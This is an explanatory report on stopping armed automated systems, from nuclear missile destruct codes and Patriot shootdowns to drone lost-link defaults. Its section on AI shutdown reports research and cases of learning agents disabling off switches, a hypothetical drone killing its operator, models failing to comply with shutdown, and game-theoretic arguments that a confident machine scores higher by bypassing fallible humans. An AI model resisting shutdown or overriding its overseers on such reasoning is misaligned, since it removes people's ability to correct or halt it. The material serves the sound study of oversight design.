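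Frankel wanted nearly the opposite of the rocket-range rule, under which the rocket's owner does not control the destruct command. He argued that only the people who may order a launch can say which launches are unauthorized, so they must also hold the power to destroy the missile. If they legally delegate launch authority, they must delegate destruct authority to the same level. Below that level, where crews only carry out orders, different people should handle launching and destroying.

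The difference makes sense because a range officer decides whether a rocket is about to cross a line on a map, which an outsider can do as well as the owner can. An officer deciding whether to destroy a nuclear missile after launch would need to know whether the president ordered the launch, and radar can't show that.

Frankel's rule protects against a rogue crew or a faulty circuit, but, like the two-key rule for Minuteman crews, it does not protect against a president who is wrong to order a launch, because the same president would decide whether to destroy the missiles.

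Delegating launch authority also makes the destruct codes harder to guard. Blair (2014) describes declassified papers in which successive presidents gave conditional launch authority to senior and mid-grade generals and admirals. President Eisenhower was so nervous about these instructions that he did not want them written down, according to the National Security Archive. Each of those officers would also have needed access to destruct codes, which would have given spies more targets. The Soviet Union refused to delegate launch authority in advance, so it would have had less trouble guarding its codes.

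### The risk of weakening the missile

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked his system mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They were even more hostile to permissive action links, which US naval weapons did not have at the time. If they had to accept one, they somewhat preferred the destruct system, since it would leave a captain free to fire and let someone else destroy the missile in flight.

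Random faults would cause few losses. If the mechanism wrongly destroyed one missile in 1,000, a full launch of 400 would lose 0.4 of a missile on average, which would not lead any enemy to attack. A design error shared by every missile would be far more serious, and flight tests are a poor way to find one. At four launches a year, ten years of tests without a failure would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 7 percent. The Air Force would have to rely mostly on testing components on the ground, as rocket ranges do.

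### Would leaders launch more readily?

One objection is that being able to destroy missiles in flight could make a president more reckless about launching them. He might launch to frighten an opponent, intending to destroy the missiles before they land, or launch on a doubtful warning because the decision no longer seems final.

Frankel thought 40 years of nuclear history made such games of chicken unlikely, but in December 1975 senior US officials discussed whether to let Moscow believe that the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets", according to minutes that the National Security Archive describes. He was talking about appearances, not proposing a launch, but a recallable missile would have made the bluff more tempting.

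Frankel also considered it an advantage that his system would make launch on warning more credible. Leaders would have about 20 extra minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether the attack was real. But if the threat to launch on warning is more credible, leaders are probably more willing to carry it out, and the warnings have often been poor. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that US missiles were under attack (National Security Archive, 2019).

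Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often recall would work. Suppose recall fails one time in four, counting cases where the other side retaliates before it sees the missiles destroyed. Each mistaken launch is then a quarter as dangerous as before. If leaders also become four times as likely to make a mistaken launch, the benefit disappears.

Recall seems much more likely to work for one missile than for hundreds. A Russian president who sees a single missile and gets an immediate call from Washington can wait, because one warhead cannot disarm Russia. If he sees 300, he might lose most of his land-based force by waiting, and he has only American assurances that the missiles will blow up in time. So the case for Frankel's system is fairly strong for the accidents he designed it for, but weak for using it to support launch on warning.

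A government could separate the two uses by sending the code that disables the destruct mechanism with every launch order, including one given on warning. Frankel would have kept the mechanism active after a launch on warning, so that leaders could still correct a mistake. Disabling it would rule out that correction, but a president would then have no reason to think a launch order could be reversed.

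### The proposal returns

John Allen, a retired Marine general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Peter Levin, who heads a technology company, revived the idea in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on September 29, 2024. They want the Pentagon to build the capability into Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III. They argue that officials have greatly underestimated how well modern engineering can protect a missile from interference. They propose a one-way encrypted link that would let the president abort an attack, with codes that crews could load just before launch.

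A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and a destruct signal could reach it during most of the flight. As the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot ionized gas around it blocks radio for up to a minute, which leaves only a few seconds for a last command before the warhead explodes.

The article's account of what the command would do is less convincing than Frankel's. It proposes blowing up the rocket as it climbs, sending it into outer space or disarming the warhead. But a Minuteman is too slow to escape the Earth's gravity and, as Frankel pointed out, the country below cannot see that a warhead has been disarmed. The article also contains little about insiders and assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

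Allen and Levin have a broader aim than Frankel. They would let a president call off a launch he had ordered himself, either after a mistake or because the two sides had made peace. That makes the recklessness objection more important, and they do not address it. Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An American destruct system would not have helped if he had believed the warning, because the missiles launched in response would have been Soviet.

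Neither the Pentagon nor the Air Force appears to have replied in public. The question is more pressing because the new Sentinel missiles will have the same option to launch while under attack as the Minuteman, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. The official case against a destruct system still seems to rest on Power's remark about spies, made decades before Frankel proposed the disable code.

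## How long a stop takes to reach a whole force

A leader would have up to half an hour to destroy one stray missile in flight. With a large automated force, every minute of delay allows more attacks. Suppose an army has a thousand machines and each attacks once every ten minutes. Together they make 100 attacks a minute, so a stop that takes three minutes allows 300 attacks.

Five delays make up those three minutes. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the force and prove to the machines that the order is genuine. The order then has to reach them, and attacks already under way have to finish. The table shows an illustrative split of the three minutes, with the nearest real figure for each delay.

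| Delay | Nearest real figure | In the example | Attacks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | About 5 seconds for a failing Titan IV rocket, including the decision | 60 seconds | 100 |
| Decide | 3 to 5 seconds for a range safety officer; about a minute for a Patriot crew | 60 seconds | 100 |
| Authenticate | About a minute for a Minuteman crew, including the launch | 30 seconds | 50 |
| Transmit | At most a quarter of a second on most US rocket ranges | 15 seconds | 25 |
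| Finish | 18 seconds for a drone on its last 500 meters | 15 seconds | 25 |

The Patriot figure is the time the crew had to decide whether to fire, as given in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Minuteman figure is a rough estimate from former launch officers. No armed force seems to have published timings for stopping a large automated force.

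In the example, people account for most of the delay. Doubling the speed of the radio link would prevent about 12 attacks, while halving the commander's decision time would prevent 50. Noticing the problem can also take far longer than a minute. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, and OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

If 1 percent of the machines never receive the order, those ten keep making one attack a minute between them. In five hours they make another 300 attacks, as many as the whole force made during the original delay, and a faster order would not have prevented any of them. The ten stop when they run out of ammunition, when someone reaches them, or when their permission to attack expires, if it does. An AI system that receives the order and disobeys it would add to the number still attacking.

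### The Patriot crews of 2003

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Programmers had set the criteria for that class broadly, to cover missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules and fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

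The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew, so more information would have been safer than a longer wait. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

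The second shootdown, on April 2, happened after the order to bring launchers to "ready" set off an automatic engagement of a false missile track. Hawley (2017), whose *Patriot Wars* draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot, much of it as an Army psychologist, blames radar interference for the false track. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there.

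Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge because he had not done so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair. He doubts the crew knew for certain that they had engaged the jet. The officer had only meant to get ready to fire, and on Hawley's account he could have stopped the second attack only if he had realized that his order had started it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) gives a different account of both shootdowns, in which people kept the final decision to fire.

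In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery targeted the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. The pilot could stop the battery without relying on its crew, though a call to halt it would have been better than a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign. Two mistaken shootdowns in that many flights is about one in 20,000, so an operator would see the system handle a great many tracks correctly before the one that needed a halt. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

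Hawley argues that nobody can rely on a human monitor to step in quickly. People who only monitor a machine are slower to notice an abnormal event and to retake control than people who operate it themselves. He argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. He draws on a long career and a review of earlier research rather than a new experiment, but he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992.

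After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that getting permission often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to intercept.

### How fast people decide with AI advice

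*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the best recent experiment on trust in such systems. The experiment compared 236 West Point cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

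Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They were almost twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent), but whether the adviser was an AI made little difference to them. These results are encouraging, but the researchers surveyed the public three years earlier, and no lives depended on the answers. Even in practice rounds with no time limit, cadets were right only 77 percent of the time.

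The experimenters set the time limits, so the results do not show how long a supervisor needs to catch a mistake. Teaching operators to distrust their machines would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the crew rejected what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

Evidence from current wars is weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon's Maven software gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. At a congressional hearing that September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn described a similar change in her country, from hours to minutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes her as saying, "The approval button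 alone does not demonstrate the control."

Two more dramatic figures are weaker evidence. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes an invented scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike, 30 of them for legal advice. Israeli personnel reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender system, but Israel's military called the reporting baseless, and Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong.

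These times are all for approving an attack. Calling one off may take longer because someone first has to realize the attack is a mistake. Faster approvals also mean that more attacks happen during a slow stop. If AI advice let each machine in the example attack every five minutes instead of every ten, 600 attacks would happen during the same three-minute stop.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges face a similar problem and partly solve it by automating the first decision to halt. US exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic pause of just five seconds in one heavily traded futures contract was enough for its price to stop falling and start to recover.

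Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such breaker on its own orders. On August 1, 2012, a faulty update made its software flood the market with unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff trying to stop the trades removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses.

A military circuit breaker would halt machines when their behavior crossed a preset limit, such as too many attacks in a minute or an attack on something sending a friendly signal. In the example, people spend 150 seconds noticing the fault, deciding and authenticating. A breaker that detected the fault in ten seconds would replace those steps, cutting the stop to 40 seconds and the number of attacks from 300 to about 67.

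A breaker on each machine would not need a radio. If every machine had to stop after 12 attacks on one mission, the ten that never received the order would all stop within two hours.

Choosing what should trip the breaker is hard. A breaker tripped by the number of attacks would stop a machine that fires too often, but not one that attacks the wrong targets at the normal rate. It would not have tripped in either of the Patriot accidents, which were 11 days apart. A check for friendly signals would have missed the Tornado because its transponder was not replying.

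A market halt also stops buyers and sellers together, while a breaker on an air-defense gun stops only one side, and a heavy raid is exactly when the gun should be firing unusually often. An enemy who knew the limit could send cheap decoys to trip it. An alarm that makes an operator look at the target is probably safer than an automatic halt for air defense, but the automatic halt makes more sense for attack drones over a city.

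People may also change their behavior as a limit approaches. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days, two of which it had cut short. Many analysts blamed the early closes on investors rushing to sell before a halt locked them in. A commander with two attacks left under a cap might similarly use them on doubtful targets before the machines stop.

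### Broadcast or relay

An order can be broadcast from one transmitter to every machine at once, or passed from machine to machine. A broadcast takes the same time for ten machines as for ten thousand, but it misses any that are behind a hill or out of range, and if the transmitter fails, no machine receives the order. Relaying the order can reach machines behind a hill, but it takes more steps.

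Suppose headquarters contacts one machine, each machine passes the order to two more, and every step takes a second. The order reaches a thousand machines in ten seconds, so relaying it adds little delay compared with a broadcast. The loss of reliability is more serious. If each step works 99 percent of the time, a broadcast misses ten machines on average, while the relay misses about 86, because almost half the machines are ten steps from headquarters and one broken link cuts off every machine beyond it.

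The usual remedy is for every machine to repeat the order to all its neighbors. If three neighbors each have a 90 percent chance of getting the order through to a machine, and the links fail independently, that machine would miss it one time in a thousand. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had only one neighbor to relay through.

A force could use both methods, broadcasting the order first and then relaying it between machines to reach any that missed it. A halted machine would have to keep its radio on, since one that powers down as soon as it gets the order cannot pass it on.

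### Why headquarters cannot be sure that everyone has stopped

Computer scientists call the basic difficulty the two generals problem, or the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He will not attack until he knows it arrived, so the second general sends a reply. The second general then does not know whether his reply arrived, and will not attack until he does. Each further reply leaves its sender with the same doubt.

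No cleverer exchange of messages would work either. Suppose one did, and take the shortest that works. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, or they would fail to act together. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

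Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, meaning that both generals know of the attack, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. Messages that might not arrive cannot create common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* draws the consequence that under any correct procedure, neither general ever attacks.

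Stopping is easier than this in one way, because a machine that receives a halt order can stop at once, without waiting for confirmation that the others have stopped or that headquarters knows the order arrived. The proof still rules out certainty on both sides. If a machine's acknowledgment gets through, headquarters knows that the order arrived, but the machine has no confirmation that headquarters received its reply. If no acknowledgment comes, headquarters cannot tell whether the machine missed the order or only the reply was lost.

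Suppose each message has a 10 percent chance of being lost in either direction. After one broadcast to a thousand machines, about 900 stop, and headquarters receives about 810 acknowledgments. Of the 190 silent machines, 90 have stopped and 100 are still attacking. If the losses are independent, about seven machines are silent after three broadcasts, and one of those is still attacking. The losses are not independent if a machine's receiver is broken, because that machine will miss every broadcast.

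Headquarters should therefore warn people near every silent machine as if it were still attacking. Destroying the silent machines is riskier, because six out of seven of them have already stopped after three broadcasts. Some may also be standing among civilians or friendly troops.

The full problem returns when a stop has to be all or nothing, for example when two batteries protect each other and one cannot safely halt alone. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised a method that uses chance to reduce the risk that only one halts. One battery picks a random secret number between 1 and *R*, the number of message rounds, and includes it in its messages. Each battery tracks how many levels deep its knowledge of the other's knowledge goes, and halts only if that depth reaches the secret number. The two depths never differ by more than one, so an enemy who can block messages but not read them would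 have to guess the number to make one battery halt without the other.

The enemy's chance of success is 1 in *R*. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) proved in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that no method can do better against such an enemy. After 100 rounds, there could still be a 1 percent chance that one battery halts while the other keeps firing. If a commander can make it safe for one battery to halt before the other, perhaps by moving a third into position to cover both, each can halt as soon as it receives the order.

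## Whether AI systems will obey a stop order

A stop order can reach a machine and pass every check but still fail because the onboard software does not act on it. In most armed drones flying today, that would be a software bug. A program that matches camera images against a list of targets does not learn in flight or make plans, and it usually cannot interfere with its own receiver. It is harder to make sure a system will stop if it learns by trial and error or plans several moves ahead, because a halt can lower the score it is designed to maximize.

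### How a program can come to avoid its off switch

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually repeats the actions that earned more. Such a program can learn to avoid being stopped without fearing death. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose operator sometimes presses a red button to halt it. If the robot happens to block the way to the button on one run, that run lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot becomes more likely to block the button again. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors would not help, because locking a door or disabling the operator would lengthen the run just as well.

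*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a puzzle small enough to calculate. A robot crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the way it enters a corridor where, half the time, it must stand still until the run ends at step 100. A button off to one side disables the stop.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a task in which an agent can take a direct route and risk being stopped in a corridor, or make a detour to press a button that disables the stop. The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the agent finishes, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. A run that ends in the corridor scores −100. If the stop occurs in half of runs, leaving it alone averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29, while disabling it guarantees 38. Pressing the button would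 still score higher on average if the stop occurred in only 3 percent of runs.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch enabled. The machine's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which scores zero; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

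Suppose the machine calculates a 0.6 probability that its action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. The average results are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Letting a well-informed human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, a machine never does worse by waiting for the human's decision than by acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, because the human's decision carries information that the machine lacks.

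The advantage of waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to a human who chooses wrongly at a rate *e*. Waiting in the example is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This value falls below zero when *e* exceeds about 43 percent, and the machine then does better to switch itself off. If the machine is more confident, acting becomes better than waiting at a much lower error rate.

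| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

West Point cadets who classified aircraft in practice rounds were wrong 23 percent of the time. If commanders judged strikes no better than that, a machine with 90 percent confidence in its action would score higher by bypassing them. Bypassing the human is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

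A machine made too unsure of its goal is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that, in their model, the human is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the machine might do best to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

For weapons, the larger difficulty is that the software may account for uncertainty about what a target is but not about whether destroying it is worthwhile. A targeting program may give a 70 percent probability that an object is a tank, yet treat it as certain that destroying a tank earns points. A truce changes the value of the attack, not the identity of the object. Because the program has no uncertainty about that value, it belongs in the bottom row of the table, where a commander's halt order gives it no new information.

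### Safe interruptibility

Another approach keeps the program's goal and changes how it learns from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the outdoor robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. This cuts the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers considered the outdoor job more important. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

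A program is safely interruptible if, however often people stop it, it learns to behave as though nobody would ever stop it again. It then has no reason to avoid a stop or to provoke one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. Q-learning rates an action by the best action available afterwards, so a forced stop does not lower the rating. Sarsa, a similar method, rates an action by the one that followed, even if it was forced, so it needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

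The proof for these methods assumes that the machine can get from any situation to any other and try every action endlessly. A drone that has crashed cannot try again. The stop also has to fail occasionally while the program is learning, so that the program can explore everything. Under one of the proof's schedules for these failures, with its constant set to 1, a pressed button would still have about a 7 percent chance of doing nothing at a given step after a million steps.

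An army could avoid both problems by training the program in advance and freezing it before deployment. Riedl and Harrison's small simulation gives some support for this. They trained a program for 10,000 runs without using the stop button, then began pressing it. The program lost 43 percent of its reward but never disabled the button.

It is less clear whether the guarantee extends to the methods behind today's leading AI. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about "policy-search" methods, which include the policy-gradient methods developers commonly use to train large language models. Leike and colleagues write that unmodified policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

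The main reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could be impossible to control. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) points out that safe interruptibility changes only what a program learns after it is stopped. It does not address a system that foresees a stop and works out that the stop would keep it from finishing its task. Freezing the program so that it no longer learns does not answer this objection, because the program can still plan.

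### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the broader aim of building an AI system that lets its makers correct what they see as their mistakes, including by shutting it down. The term usually also implies that the system does not mislead its operators and that any machine it builds or directs can be stopped too.

In a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and three colleagues looked for a way to adjust a program's goal so that it would accept being switched off and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was indifference, in which the machine scores the same whether it disables its off switch or switches itself off.

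One way to make a program indifferent to being stopped is to reward it for halting with as many points as it loses by not finishing its task. If a drone's software calculates that finishing the mission is worth 10 points, a halt must also earn 10. If a halt earned 9, the software would score higher by evading halts, causing failed stops, and if it earned 11, the software would score higher by provoking them, causing false stops. The right figure also changes during the flight as the chance of success rises or falls, and Riedl and Harrison note that it is hard to calculate.

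The main objection to making a machine indifferent to shutdown is that it would have no reason to keep its off switch working. If an update accidentally disconnected the stop receiver, the software would gain nothing by reporting the fault. Wängberg and colleagues list the more extreme option of a system that prefers to be shut down. That might be acceptable in a laboratory, but military machines with this preference would shut themselves down at the first opportunity.

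### Tests, and a drone that never existed

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on a text version of the warehouse puzzle, none of which was among the most capable at the time. The model with the best safety score, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, walked into the corridor's stop tile instead of disabling it. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

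The score alone therefore does not prove that a model will obey or resist a stop order. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46, close to the −50 a robot would get if it never reached the goal in the 50 steps allowed, so it probably got lost. In other tests, some recent AI models have sometimes failed to comply with shutdown.

The best-known military example is a hypothetical story that spread quickly as a report of a real simulation. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for vetoing strikes and, after it was trained not to do that, destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that an Air Force spokesperson said the service had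 run no such simulation and called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment". Hamilton also said that he had misspoken. The story illustrates the red-button argument, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

### A stop that bypasses the software

None of this work gives an army a way to certify that a learning system will obey. Engineers can instead add a separate receiver and cut-off switch, like those used at rocket ranges, so that the stop doesn't depend on the system obeying. On a gun, the switch can cut the firing circuit and leave the radar running.

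If a drone's main computer has no connection to the switch that carries out a stop order, it cannot block the order, whether because of a bug, a badly chosen reward, malicious code in the targeting program or anything else. Nobody can test a learning program in every situation it might encounter, but with this design the army only has to establish that the receiver and switch work, which it can test on a few hundred drones.

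If the software that steers a vehicle keeps learning between missions, it could come to favor low routes behind hills, because halt orders rarely reach it there and missions that aren't halted score higher. Freezing the software before deployment would prevent this, and testers could check whether a new version spends more time out of radio contact than the old one.

Riedl and Harrison propose a different kind of button, which halts the vehicle and connects the program to a simulated world where it continues to earn reward. The program loses no reward by being stopped, which directly addresses its incentive to resist a stop. However, the switch to the simulation relies on software, and a convincing simulation of a battlefield would be hard to build. The button could therefore supplement a separate circuit but not replace it.

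A switch on each vehicle is much less effective when an AI system also runs the force. Suppose a planning program directs 200 drones and sends 20 of them to the wrong village. A commander cuts the power to those 20. The program records 20 lost drones and sends 20 more, as it would if the enemy had shot them down. It has not disobeyed an order, because nobody told it the targets were wrong. Commanders would also need a way to block the program's orders before they reach the weapons, using equipment the program does not control.

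The planning software may also manage the radio network. If so, a halt order sent over that network passes through the same software the commander is trying to stop, and the software could delay or drop the order. A separate radio link avoids this, but near a heavily jammed front, the machines' own relay network may be the only link that works.

Status reports have the same weakness. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical surveillance system that raises false alarms so that its operators will not shut it down for poor performance. An ordinary bug could also make a screen show a drone as halted while it is still flying. A sensor that measures the motor's electrical current and reports over a separate link would be a better check. Commanders also need independent information before they order a halt. Even a perfect off switch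 would have been little use to OpenAI in the week or so before it traced the July 2026 attack to its own agents.

A stop can also work perfectly and still be too dangerous to use. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that a guarantee of safe interruption for one learning machine does not carry over to several that learn from one another. In its example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, the passenger in the front car, often brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. The car behind learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake on a snowy bend, although his brakes still work.

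Drones that learn together could develop a similar formation, in which halting any one of them exposes friendly troops. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such machines can regain a form of the guarantee if they can detect one another's interruptions and leave the affected moments out of their training. This has to be done during training. Once a formation is in use, a commander who wants to halt one drone must first find other cover for the troops.

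## What armed machines do when the link is lost

A separate stop circuit still has to receive a signal, and on a front where signals are jammed, many machines are out of contact for part of each mission. Engineers must therefore choose in advance what a machine will do when it receives nothing. Every choice endangers someone, and an enemy who knows what the machine will do can trigger that behavior by cutting the link.

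### How a machine detects a lost link

Each heartbeat from the control station resets a timer on the machine, and the lost-link behavior starts if the timer runs out. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot program that both hobbyists and armed forces use, normally waits five seconds. Its users can choose whether the aircraft then lands, flies home or carries on with its mission.

Partial jamming makes a short timer unreliable. Suppose a heartbeat signal goes out every second and the machine treats five misses in a row as a lost link. If 10 percent of heartbeats are lost at random, a false alarm occurs about once in 31 hours of flight. If weak jamming blocks half of them, a false alarm occurs about once a minute. Yet the link still works, and an operator who repeated an order every second would get it through in two seconds on average. Requiring ten misses in a row would increase the time between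 false alarms to about 34 minutes.

A link can also fail in only one direction. In May 2009 a US Predator drone lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, and later disappeared, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). A drone in that condition may still receive every heartbeat, so its timer never runs out, even though its crew receives no data from it. One remedy is for the control station to stop sending heartbeats when it gets no data back.

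Heartbeat signals may also come from a computer whose operators have left or died. If a machine's default action should depend on whether a person is in charge, someone has to confirm regularly that a person is, as Minuteman ground crews do by answering a prompt every six hours.

### What each default puts at risk

| Default | Who is in danger | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold in place | Anyone who runs into the machine, and troops who needed its help | Jam it, then capture or destroy it while it waits |
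| Return to base | People under the route home and at the base | Follow it home, or feed it a false position |
| Land at once | People at the landing place | Jam it over ground the enemy holds and collect it |
| Continue to an approved target | Civilians who arrive, or troops who surrender, after the approval | Move the target away and leave a decoy |
| Continue freely | Anyone in the area who resembles a target | Place decoys beside the attacker's own troops |
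| Self-destruct | People below or nearby | Jam a whole force to destroy it |

Designers can chain these responses. A drone might circle for five minutes in case contact returns, then fly home, and land wherever it is if the battery runs low.

When the link returns, an operator should have to approve the target again before a drone resumes its attack. If the drone resumes as soon as it receives a heartbeat signal, it may strike a place that has changed completely during 20 minutes without contact.

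### Boats that stopped where they were

Holding position can create a hazard even at sea, where it seems the mildest default because an idle boat stays afloat. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and "automatically idled", according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews were towing them to shore until 9 a.m. the next day.

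The boats seem to have idled because they rejected commands, not because they lost the link, although the idling looks like a fail-safe. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril, which made the software, described a fault that it fixed before testing resumed.

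Two months later, in a separate test off California, a drone boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also reported that a drone boat under tow a few weeks earlier had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. An idle machine may therefore be unsafe to approach, so a switch outside the software should cut the engine before anyone attaches a rope.

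In August 2025 a global failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story based partly on internal Navy documents, does not establish whether the boats had orders to idle or had no orders to follow. Either way, one fault stopped the whole group, and setting each boat's timer more carefully would not have prevented it.

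An enemy could seize drifting boats. In August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship began towing an unarmed US Navy sail drone in the Persian Gulf. The Iranians released it only after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. The Navy would have needed many more ships to protect two dozen drones spread over a wide area.

### Aircraft that should have flown home

Large surveillance drones are usually set to return to base when the link is lost, since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair and its owners want to recover it. Returning requires a working autopilot, a correct position, and software that starts the right program.

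On August 2, 2010, a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 1.4 tonnes, lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It was programmed to return to base but veered northwest instead. It flew 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before the operators switched to another ground control station and regained control, according to the Navy captain quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). FlightGlobal reported that the Navy found a software anomaly.

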